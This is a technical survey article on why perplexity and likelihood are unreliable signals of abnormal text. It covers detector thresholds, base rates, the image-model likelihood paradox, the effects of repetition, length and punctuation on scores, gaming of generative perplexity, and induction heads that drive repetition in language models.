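# Likelihood and perplexity as unreliable signals of abnormal text in language models

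## What perplexity measures and why it is used to find abnormal text

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words in the text. Researchers use it mainly to compare models on the same text, where a lower perplexity means better prediction. They can also compare texts by measuring the perplexity of each with the same model. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes both uses and treats a change in perplexity between datasets as a possible sign that the data have shifted.

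Using perplexity to find abnormal text takes little effort, because an existing model can compute it for any string and nobody has to collect examples of abnormal text or say in advance what the abnormality will look like. Developers therefore use it to catch inputs unlike a system's training data, reject garbled prompts, filter out poor web pages and identify machine-written essays. These uses all implicitly assume that predictable text is normal, but a page that repeats one sentence forty times is abnormal despite being highly predictable, and a good poem may be hard to predict without being abnormal.

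### From next-token probabilities to a single number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The model can use these next-token probabilities to compute the probability of a whole string. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives the example "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk". A language model should give this sentence a far higher probability than the same twelve words in scrambled order.

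The step from single tokens to strings uses the chain rule of probability. For a text x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ,

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁ x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The rule itself is exact. Whatever error there is comes from the model's estimates of the separate factors.

Every factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks with each token, and for a document of ordinary length it soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Programs avoid this by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text:

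log P(x) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

It is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more probable the text. As a score for comparing texts it has an obvious defect, since a long text nearly always has a lower log-likelihood than a short one. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tried the raw probability of a text as a detection score and found it highly sensitive to length. Perplexity deals with this by averaging over the tokens before it undoes the logarithm:

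perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) × log P(x) )

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The probability of the text is their product, 1/128. The negative base-2 logarithms of the token probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, which add up to 7 bits for the text, or 1.75 bits per token. The perplexity is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. Natural logarithms give the same perplexity, since the total is then 4.85, the average is 1.21, and e to the power 1.21 is also about 3.4.

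*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of perplexity, in which a value of k corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among k equally likely options. A perplexity of 3.4 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to pick among three or four equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave probability 1 to every token that occurred. The same paper warns that a model can give even a false statement a very low perplexity.

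Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a toy language of three words, red, green and blue. One model gives each word a probability of 1/3 at every step, so the string "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3. A second model, fitted to data in which red was common, gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Under this model, the same string has a perplexity of 1.89, and a string of five reds would have a perplexity of only 1.25. Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model. The textbook's figures for real prose also vary with the model. On a test set of 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that ignores context has a perplexity of 962, one that uses the preceding word has 170, and one that uses the two preceding words has 109.

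A perplexity of 40 means little unless one knows which model produced it. Jurafsky and Martin point out that perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. A model that splits words into smaller pieces averages over more tokens, many of which are easy to predict once the word has begun.

### From a score to a detector

Setting a threshold on perplexity turns it into a detector of abnormal text. Arora and colleagues compute a score s(x) for each input and label the input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning not drawn from the same source as the training data, if s(x) falls below a preset cut-off. Their score is the reciprocal of perplexity, so the rule flags inputs whose perplexity is above a certain level.

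The model does not provide a cut-off between normal and abnormal text. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) describes three options for a similar score on images, which also apply to text. The first is to use no cut-off and inspect only the most extreme cases. The second is to set the cut-off at a chosen percentile of the scores of known normal data. The third, the only one that uses information about what the detector is supposed to find, is to tune the cut-off to a desired error rate using examples of abnormal data.

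High perplexity is the warning sign in three of the four main uses. An OOD detector for text typically computes perplexity with a scoring model trained on the same kind of data as the system it protects. Arora and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the normal data for each task. The detector treats inputs with high perplexity as foreign, and the system can decline to answer them or pass them to a person. A prompt filter checks requests in much the same way before they reach a chatbot. Some attacks add strings of apparently random characters to a request, and these strings have very high perplexity.

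The third use is selecting training data. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a Facebook AI pipeline that extracts usable text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The pipeline removes duplicates, identifies the language of each document and then selects documents close to a high-quality source such as Wikipedia. *CCMatrix* (2019), which reused the pipeline to find translated sentences, explains that the last step is done by training a language model on Wikipedia and keeping only the documents to which that model gives a low perplexity. "Normal" text here means text similar to an encyclopaedia, which is a much narrower standard than good writing.

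AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, reverse the rule and treat low perplexity as suspicious. The reasoning is that a language model tends to choose high-probability tokens, and that another language model will also assign them high probability. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three AI systems rewrote personal narratives by human writers, and GPT-2 scored both versions. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8 and the rewrites 17.7 (GPT-5.4), 20.7 (Claude Sonnet) and 21.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). All three sets of rewrites scored lower, as expected, but the gap was 1.18 standard deviations for GPT-5.4 and only 0.19 for Gemini, which is too small for any cut-off to separate most of Gemini's rewrites from the originals.

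GPT-2 wrote none of those texts. Detectors commonly score text with a model that didn't write it, because the people who run them seldom know which system produced a suspect text or have access to its probabilities. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) does this by design. It uses one small, freely available scoring model unrelated to the generator, and computes each document's perplexity before and after shuffling. Its features include the difference and the ratio between the two values.

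OOD detectors, prompt filters and data filters flag text with unusually high perplexity, while AI-text detectors flag text with unusually low perplexity. No perplexity value is therefore normal in itself, and a detector that checks only one end of the scale misses abnormal text at the other.

### How well a detector does, and how often it is right

Papers on detectors often report the false-positive rate and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The false-positive rate is the share of normal texts that the detector wrongly flags. It depends on the cut-off, as does recall, the share of abnormal texts that the detector catches. AUROC sums up performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen abnormal text as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than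 guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank the normal text as more abnormal.

If three normal texts have perplexities of 12, 20 and 30 and two abnormal texts have 25 and 60, there are six ways to pair an abnormal text with a normal one. The abnormal text has the higher perplexity in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cut-off at 22, the detector catches both abnormal texts but also flags one of the three normal texts. With a cut-off at 40, it flags no normal texts but misses one of the two abnormal ones. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends only on how the texts are ranked, so Arora and colleagues also report the false-positive rate at the cut-off that catches 95% of the OOD texts.

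Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged text is abnormal, because that also depends on how common abnormal texts are. Suppose 100 out of a million texts are abnormal, and the detector catches 99% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 99 abnormal texts and 9,999 normal ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than 1% of the 10,098 flagged texts are abnormal.

The detector in this example is excellent by the usual standard, AUROC, because 99% recall at a 1% false-positive rate guarantees a score of at least 0.98. For even half of its alarms to be genuine, its false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. The example is plausible. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that the prior probability of an anomaly is only slightly above zero in most real settings, and criticises test sets in which a third or more of the data is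 anomalous. The paper is about data such as sensor readings, but the same arithmetic applies to text. The problem is milder where the abnormal class is large, as it may well be in a raw web crawl, and severe where a detector screens many honest writers or harmless prompts to find a few bad ones.

### The warning from image models

All of this assumes that abnormal inputs get lower probability than normal ones, which seemed a safe assumption for a long time. The idea of training a model on the data and rejecting inputs with low probability density goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. By the late 2010s, neural networks could model images well enough for researchers to try it seriously.

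In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) ran the test on images. They trained Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then gave it pictures from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that the model had never seen. Glow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The results below are in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value in an image using the model's probabilities. As with bits per token, a lower figure means a more probable input.

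| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | One uniform colour | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST handwritten digits | 1.833 |

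Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of about one bit per value means that the average SVHN house number takes some 3,300 fewer bits to encode than the average CIFAR-10 test photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted, so a few odd pictures did not cause the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in two other families of image model, and it persisted when they averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models. The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs the lower likelihood, as one would hope.

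The results for uniform colour and random pixels in the table suggest what the score was tracking, and Serrà and colleagues investigated this in 2019. They scored a dozen image collections with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Uniform images were the most probable, followed by drawings and digits on plain backgrounds, and random noise was the least probable. When they smoothed noise images into progressively larger blocks of colour, the likelihood rose at each step. Across the collections, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation below −0.9, so the likelihood behaved almost like a measure of how simple a picture is. As a detector, it did worse than chance on simple images, with an AUROC of 0.083 for SVHN and 0.024 for uniform images. Reversing the rule would have fixed those two cases but failed on random noise, which the original rule separated perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

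Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) extended this finding in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of network and found roughly the same order, from simple to complex, in nearly all of them. One of the networks, iGPT, is especially relevant to language models because it predicts an image pixel by pixel, using the same chain rule and general design as GPT. When they retrained iGPT on only the most complex training image, by its own ranking, it still ordered the test images almost as before, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.96. Glow behaved similarly, but PixelCNN++, another pixel-by-pixel model, had a correlation of only 0.13.

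Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to the lower pixel variance of SVHN, but Lu and colleagues reversed the ranking with a small amount of noise that barely changed the variance. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that for continuous data such as images, even a perfect model of the density would not define what an anomaly is. Researchers also continue to propose remedies. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proposes disturbing each image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of normal images, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar ones. Other corrections compare the likelihood with that of a second model or with a compressed file size.

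Lu and colleagues extend their conclusion to language models, where they expect repetitive and nearly empty strings to receive high likelihood, but they report measurements only on images. There is more direct evidence from text. Arora and colleagues remarked in 2021 that repetition easily fools language models, since it raises the probability of a text considerably. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that GPT-2 has a perplexity of 25.4 on ordinary web text, with far lower values for highly repetitive text and far higher values for text close to noise. Serrà and colleagues found the same order for uniform images, photographs and random pixels.

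*Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for a newer class of text generators, shows how misleading perplexity can be. A set of 205 texts that merely repeat a passage had a perplexity of 4.14. Mixing them with texts stitched together at random produced a collection in which every text was defective, yet its perplexity was 11.32, which is 25.3% better than the reference. A common measure of vocabulary variety changed by only 0.11%.

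Examples designed to make a metric fail do not show how often it fails on the prompts, essays and web pages that detectors process in practice. If it often fails, a filter that looks only for high perplexity will let repetitive rubbish through, and an AI-text detector that looks only for low perplexity will mislabel plain or conventional human writing as machine-generated. The usefulness of perplexity for detecting abnormal text therefore depends on which properties of a string affect it, and how closely those properties match the abnormality each detector is supposed to find.

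## Effects of repetition, length and punctuation on the score

Well-written passages from a single source can have very different perplexities, although a measure of how normal a text is should give them similar values. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to score passages from WikiText-2, a collection of text from articles that Wikipedia's editors have rated good or featured. After they dropped entries of fewer than three words, 2,786 passages remained, ranging from 3 to 481 tokens with an average of 87. The passages' perplexities had a mean of 412 and a standard deviation of 3,546.

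Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so a standard deviation almost nine times the mean must come from a few enormous values. A single passage with a perplexity of 100,000 would raise the mean of the whole set by 36. The means in this experiment are therefore a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary passage. Wang and colleagues also report the "normal ratio", the share of passages whose perplexity rises after an edit. An outlier affects this ratio no more than any other passage does. Most of the edits make the text worse, so the ratio would be near 100% if perplexity measured quality well.

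### Short texts score higher

Passages shorter than 25 tokens had widely scattered perplexities, mostly between 100 and 1,000. The values fell with length and became fairly stable above 100 tokens. Shorter texts tend to have higher perplexity, even though it is averaged over the tokens, because the first tokens have little context to help predict them and make up a larger share of a short text. By the middle of a passage about a fire in Rome, for example, the subject, names and style have narrowed the choice of the next word.

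Suppose the first five tokens of a text each have a negative log-probability of 8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and every later token has one of 3.5 nats. A 10-token text then averages 5.75 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 314. The perplexity falls to 41 for a 100-token text and 35 for a 400-token text, although the tokens after the fifth are equally predictable in all three.

Wang and colleagues give a real example, two consecutive 17-token sentences about the Great Fire of Rome. The sentences had perplexities of 62.8 and 65.7 when scored separately, and 31.9 when scored together. The perplexity of a text with two equally long halves is the geometric mean of the halves' perplexities, so the second sentence's perplexity must have dropped from 65.7 to about 16 once the model had the first as context.

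Length is probably not the only reason short passages score high. Two of the six passages the paper prints to illustrate other effects are section headings between rows of equals signs, and a third is a list entry for a guitarist. A model of ordinary prose would give such unusual fragments high scores at any length. The split sentences avoid this problem, but the paper has only four examples.

A single detector cut-off therefore cannot work for texts of very different lengths. A filter that rejects text above a perplexity cut-off chosen on full articles will reject many ordinary one-line messages.

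### Repetition lowers the score

Wang and colleagues imitated a common fault of text generators by repeating the last one, five or ten tokens of each passage.

| Tokens copied | Copies added | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412.0 | 3,546.2 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235.4 | 1,333.3 | 70.2% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 87.8 | 250.8 | 24.6% |
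| Last 1 | 12 | 34.9 | 583.0 | 0.4% |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50.2 | 71.0 | 39.2% |
| Last 5 | 12 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 0% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 35.7 | 59.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 | 3 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 0% |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0% |

Doubling the last token, the first edit in the table, cut mean perplexity from 412 to 235 because perplexity fell sharply in a few extreme passages. The mean is misleading here, since perplexity rose in 70% of the passages, as it should for a small error. Adding three copies of the last ten tokens did not raise perplexity in any passage. Twelve copies brought the mean down to 4.8 with a standard deviation of 3.2, so in this case the mean does describe the typical passage. On average, those copies made up more than half of each text.

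The fall follows from averaging. A passage that costs 4 nats per token has a perplexity of e⁴, or about 55. Suppose that every later copy of the passage costs only 0.5 nats per token, since the model can predict it from the first. For a text with m copies in all, the average cost per token is

(4 + 0.5 × (m − 1)) / m

If a passage averages 4 nats per token the first time and 0.5 each time it is repeated, two copies average 2.25 nats, a perplexity of 9.5. Four copies average 1.375 nats, a perplexity of about 4, and with more copies the perplexity approaches e^0.5, or 1.65. The loss on the original passage doesn't change, but the easily predicted tokens in the repeats now outnumber the original ones.

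A loss of 0.5 nats is slightly low for a second copy. Wang and colleagues report the perplexities of six short passages before and after each one was doubled. One sentence's perplexity fell from 140.1 to 17.0, so its second copy had a perplexity of about 2.1. The same calculation gives values between 1.7 and 3.3 for all six second copies, although the originals ranged from 140 to 1,076.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran a similar test on longer passages, which reduces the effect of length. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages of about 256 tokens and added copies of the last four tokens to each. The mean perplexity under GPT-2 Large fell from 21.8 to 15.5 with ten copies, 10.7 with twenty and 8.1 with thirty. If the model had given each of the 120 tokens in thirty copies a probability of 1, the perplexity would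 have dropped to about 8.2, so the actual probabilities must have been close to 1.

He and colleagues also plotted the probability of each token in a passage that ended with repeated copies of "hard to miss." The first copy was only slightly more probable than the original phrase, but the probability rose with further copies. This matches the table above, where one extra token often raised perplexity and a dozen almost never did. Language models readily continue a pattern already in their context, and each copy makes the pattern clearer.

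RoBERTa has the same fault as GPT-2, even though it predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides rather than reading from left to right. A version of perplexity computed with it fell from 2.64 to 1.87 over the same thirty copies. BARTScore, which rates summaries and translations by the log-probability that the model BART gives them, also improved with repetition in most of its versions. Some versions penalised ten copies but rewarded thirty. BLEURT, a translation metric trained on human ratings, did better. Its score fell from 0.716 to 0.666 after ten copies but rose to 0.689 after thirty.

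Counting repeated four-token phrases revealed the problem, as their share rose from under 1% in the real passages to 38% with thirty copies. Without such a check, repetition in a collection of unfamiliar texts can reverse an OOD detector's ranking, so that the familiar texts look more unfamiliar.

### Punctuation moves the score in both directions

Wang and colleagues also removed the final punctuation mark from each passage, a change that a reader would barely notice. The mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280, although perplexity rose in only 12.5% of the passages. The standard deviation rose from 1,009 to 2,196. The starting mean of 169 differs from the earlier 412 because, according to the paper, the two experiments filtered the passages differently.

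The paper's statement that losing the last punctuation mark may significantly increase perplexity is therefore true of some passages but misleading about most. Removing all punctuation had a similar result, with a mean perplexity of 690 but an increase in only 13.7% of passages. Strings such as the list entry "Gregzilla ( Greg Harrison ) — guitar ( 2015 – current )" raised the mean. Its perplexity was 711 as written, 1,211 without the last bracket and 50,442 without any punctuation. The perplexity of an ordinary sentence in the same set of examples fell from 140 to 107 when it lost its full stop.

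Part of this may be an artefact of the data. WikiText puts a space before each full stop and comma, which was probably rare in the web pages used to train GPT-2, so deleting a mark can also remove unusual formatting. He and colleagues removed these extra spaces before scoring their own Wikipedia passages. The WikiText experiment still shows that a trivial edit can shift the score of a short text by a quarter or more in either direction. A text that lost its last character in copying, or gained stray spaces from a conversion program, may cross a cut-off for that reason alone.

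### Incoherent text with a normal score

Exact repetition is the simplest way to make worthless text predictable, but stringing together common phrases also works. He and colleagues collected the most frequent four-token phrases in WikiText, such as "in the middle of", and joined them at random into texts of 256 tokens. Real passages of that length had a perplexity of 25.6. The random texts had a perplexity of 4.5 when the phrases came from the ten most frequent, 11.6 with the top fifty and 18.2 with the top hundred. All the texts were about equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. The end of each phrase was easy to predict from its beginning, and this outweighed the lack of connection between phrases.

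This weakness matters in current research on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once and refine them over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Researchers usually cannot compute the exact probability that such a model gives a text, so they rank the models by generative perplexity, which is the perplexity GPT-2 Large assigns to each model's samples. Because repetition can lower this perplexity, papers often also report unigram entropy, which measures how varied the tokens within a sample are. A sample that uses k different tokens equally often has a unigram entropy of log k.

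Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that the pair of measures is easy to satisfy with nonsense. They built four generators that need no training and make no use of GPT-2:

- Top-k draws every token independently from the k most frequent tokens in a corpus, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror draws half a text in the same way and copies it to make the other half.
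- Periodic lists the k most frequent tokens in order of frequency, then starts the list again until the text is long enough.
- Phrase bank joins randomly chosen five-token phrases from a list of the most frequent ones.

The table compares these generators with trained models on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, using samples of 1,024 tokens. The last column gives MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones and equals 1 for a perfect match.

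| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M, a diffusion model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| A standard left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| Mirror, 5,000 tokens | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
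| Top-k, 64 tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| MDLM, a diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

Periodic always outputs the same list of common words and punctuation marks. Yet its text had a lower perplexity than that of Plaid, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the highest unigram entropy in the comparison. On a second corpus, which consists of news sentences, a list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, while real text scored 56.9 and the best trained model scored 72.1.

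Repetition accounts for most of this. A 1,024-token text made by repeating a list of 400 tokens has 400 new tokens and 624 copies. If the model predicted the copies perfectly, the new tokens could have an average loss of 7.6 nats, a perplexity of about 2,000, and the whole text would still have a perplexity of about 19.5. With a shorter list, more of the text is copied. When Franca and Tong varied the length of the list, they found a range of settings that scored between 4.7 and 7.1, with unigram entropies no different from those of trained models.

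Unlike the score of an endlessly repeated sentence, Periodic's score of 19.6 is close to the 17.1 of real text. Detectors therefore could not separate Periodic from real text by moving the cut-off or adding a second one at the low end of the scale.

A generator can also improve its generative perplexity over a collection of texts by becoming less varied, without coming any closer to real language. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, write the logarithm of this perplexity as the sum of the generator's entropy and its divergence from the scoring model. If the entropy drops by 0.3 nats per token while the divergence stays the same, the perplexity drops by 26%. They also show that small changes in sampling randomness reverse the ranking of three diffusion models, even though all their unigram entropies look reasonable. They propose varying each model's sampling randomness,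 plotting perplexity against unigram entropy, and comparing the resulting curves.

Periodic shows that this remedy is incomplete. Unigram entropy measures variety within a text, whereas the entropy in the equation measures variety across everything the generator can produce, which is zero for Periodic. More generally, *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves that for any two measures that score texts one at a time, a generator that produces only two different texts can achieve the best possible trade-off.

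Franca and Tong recommend replacing the single figure with a two-part profile. One part consists of pairwise quality judgments by a large language model, unigram entropy, and a measure of how much the token at a given position varies across samples. This last measure is zero for Periodic. The other part compares whole collections of generated and real text using MAUVE and several other distances, including a new one based on compression. This method fits one compressor to real text and another to generated text, then measures how many extra bits each needs to encode unseen text from the other source.

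No item in the profile is reliable alone. The compressor uses at most two and a half bytes of context, and its score for Mirror was only slightly worse than its score for CoBit-M (0.479 against 0.456, where lower is better). Three of the four AI judges ranked all four artificial generators below every trained model, but the fourth picked no winner in 93% of its comparisons and placed Top-k third.

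Some researchers keep perplexity and add other checks. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity alongside unigram entropy and a count of repeated four-word sequences, and marks some results with an entropy below 5 as lacking diversity. Periodic and Mirror would both pass that entropy test, but the count of repeated sequences should expose them, since both copy long stretches of their own text.

The results in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* partly support generative perplexity as a metric, although the paper's conference abstract calls it unsound. Among the twelve trained models alone, the ranking by generative perplexity had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by the most decisive AI judge. The correlation was 0.46 when the artificial generators were included. Perplexity was thus a fair guide to fluency among models meant to produce ordinary prose, but it was not a good measure of how closely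 their output as a whole resembled real text.

Amin and colleagues found that lower perplexity accompanied better text in one case but not in another. Making MDLM's sampling slightly less random cut its perplexity from 115.5 to 28.1 at 256 steps, and an AI judge's quality rating rose from 4.92 to 5.99 out of 10. In a separate comparison, DiDi-Instruct, a faster model, had perplexities 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's, yet the judge rated MDLM higher in seven of eight settings and equal in the eighth. Amin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences. When they scored the same texts with Qwen3-8B-Base, a much newer and larger model than GPT-2, DiDi-Instruct again had lower perplexity in all eight settings.

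## Why language models find repetition probable

The repetition that lowers a text's perplexity also turns up in what language models write. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and had it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. They compared several decoding methods, which are rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search tracks several candidate texts to find a continuation that is probable as a whole. Pure sampling draws every token at random according to its probability. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, also draws at random, but only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value, such as 0.95.

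The table gives the perplexity of each kind of text under GPT-2 Large itself and the share of texts that ended in a loop, meaning at least three copies of the same phrase in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
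| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Text generated by greedy decoding had about an eighth of the perplexity of human writing, and nearly three quarters of it ended in a loop. One beam-search continuation of a story about unicorns in the Andes kept repeating the name of a Mexican university.

Human text had a much lower probability per token than beam-search text, so a search that found even more probable strings would move further from human writing. A weak search therefore doesn't explain the repetition. The probabilities in human text were also more uneven, with less probable, informative words interrupting predictable stretches. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to solve the problem.

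In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) measured repetition in a transformer (the standard design for language models) that they had trained. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the n-grams (runs of n tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the next token of a human text but does not measure the quality of passages the model writes on its own. Their remedy adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each token that occurred earlier in the text but is not the correct next one, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 2.3 nats at a probability of 0.9 and 0.1 nats at a probability of 0.1. They report less repetition at about the same perplexity, so a model can repeat itself less and still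 predict human text about as well.

Their evidence that ordinary training produces wrong probabilities is weaker. The model's top guess for the next token had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token. A model with correct probabilities could show the same gap. If "the" has a 10% chance of coming next and a thousand rarer words share the other 90%, "the" is the correct top guess, even though the next word will usually be one of the rarer ones.

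### Each repeat makes the next more probable

Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, of any length, including random ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement sentence by sentence. For example, they compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", where the sentence has already appeared once.

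Researchers tested a model with 750 million parameters that was trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and a generator of random tokens, and repeated every sentence 100 times. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three groups. With further copies, the probability kept rising and then levelled off. It rose faster and reached a higher level for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

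This last result helps to explain why greedy decoding is prone to loops. It produces highly probable sentences, which are most subject to self-reinforcement. After one such sentence, a repeat is more probable than the sentence was the first time, and after several repeats, another repeat is more probable than any other continuation. Sampling makes loops less likely because it produces less probable sentences and sometimes picks a token that leads out of the loop. In the human-written Wikipedia corpus that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.02% of sentences directly repeat the one before.

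To test whether self-reinforcement sustains loops, Xu and colleagues trained the model against it. They built artificial texts by repeating a sentence many times, then penalised the model unless each token's probability fell by a fixed factor from one copy to the next. With a factor of one half, a token's probability should fall from 0.4 in one copy to 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. They report that this training reduced repetition without worsening perplexity, and improved output in story-like continuation and summarisation.

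The size of the benefit is uncertain. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) applied the same training in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, and the share of repeated token pairs in greedily decoded text fell only from 47.05% to 44.24%. They counted any repeated pair, not just whole repeated sentences, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Self-reinforcement describes how the probabilities change, but not which part of the network raises them or why training produces such a part. It also explains little about how a loop begins. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some parameters removed to save computing power, treats the beginning as a separate event. Correcting two tokens near the start of a loop often prevented it, even in the full model.

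### Attention heads that copy

An attention head is a component of a transformer that looks back over the earlier tokens and brings information from some of them to the current position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, describe a type of head that continues patterns. It works together with a head in an earlier layer:

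1. The earlier head attaches to each token a record of the token that came before it.
2. The later one, the induction head, uses these records to find a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
3. It then raises the probability that this token will come next.

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head detects that "sat" followed the earlier "cat" and makes "sat" more probable. Once the model has written "sat", the same operation makes "on" more probable, and this continues through the sentence. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by testing them on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice, where knowledge of English doesn't help. An operation that works on any tokens would also explain why Xu and colleagues found self-reinforcement in random sentences.

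Induction heads appeared abruptly in training, after the models had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and in the same period the models became much better at using a long context. Before this period, the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 nats easier. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads to form an induction head, never improved in this way. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced the benefit of context, but the paper's evidence for large models is only correlational.

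Later experiments removed induction heads from newer and larger models, though they mostly tested artificial patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted repeated sequences of artificial tokens no better than chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

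Other parts of the network seem to amplify the copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares induction heads with "repetition neurons", units elsewhere in the network that are active during repetition. In a task with ten examples of a pattern, removing the neurons reduced a model's recall by 40–68%, removing the top 3% of induction heads reduced it by 50–77%, and removing both reduced it by over 90%. The paper suggests that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which enforce it. This may not be true of all models. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) found no such specialised neurons in two models that generate protein sequences, where repetition corresponded to weak changes across many neurons.

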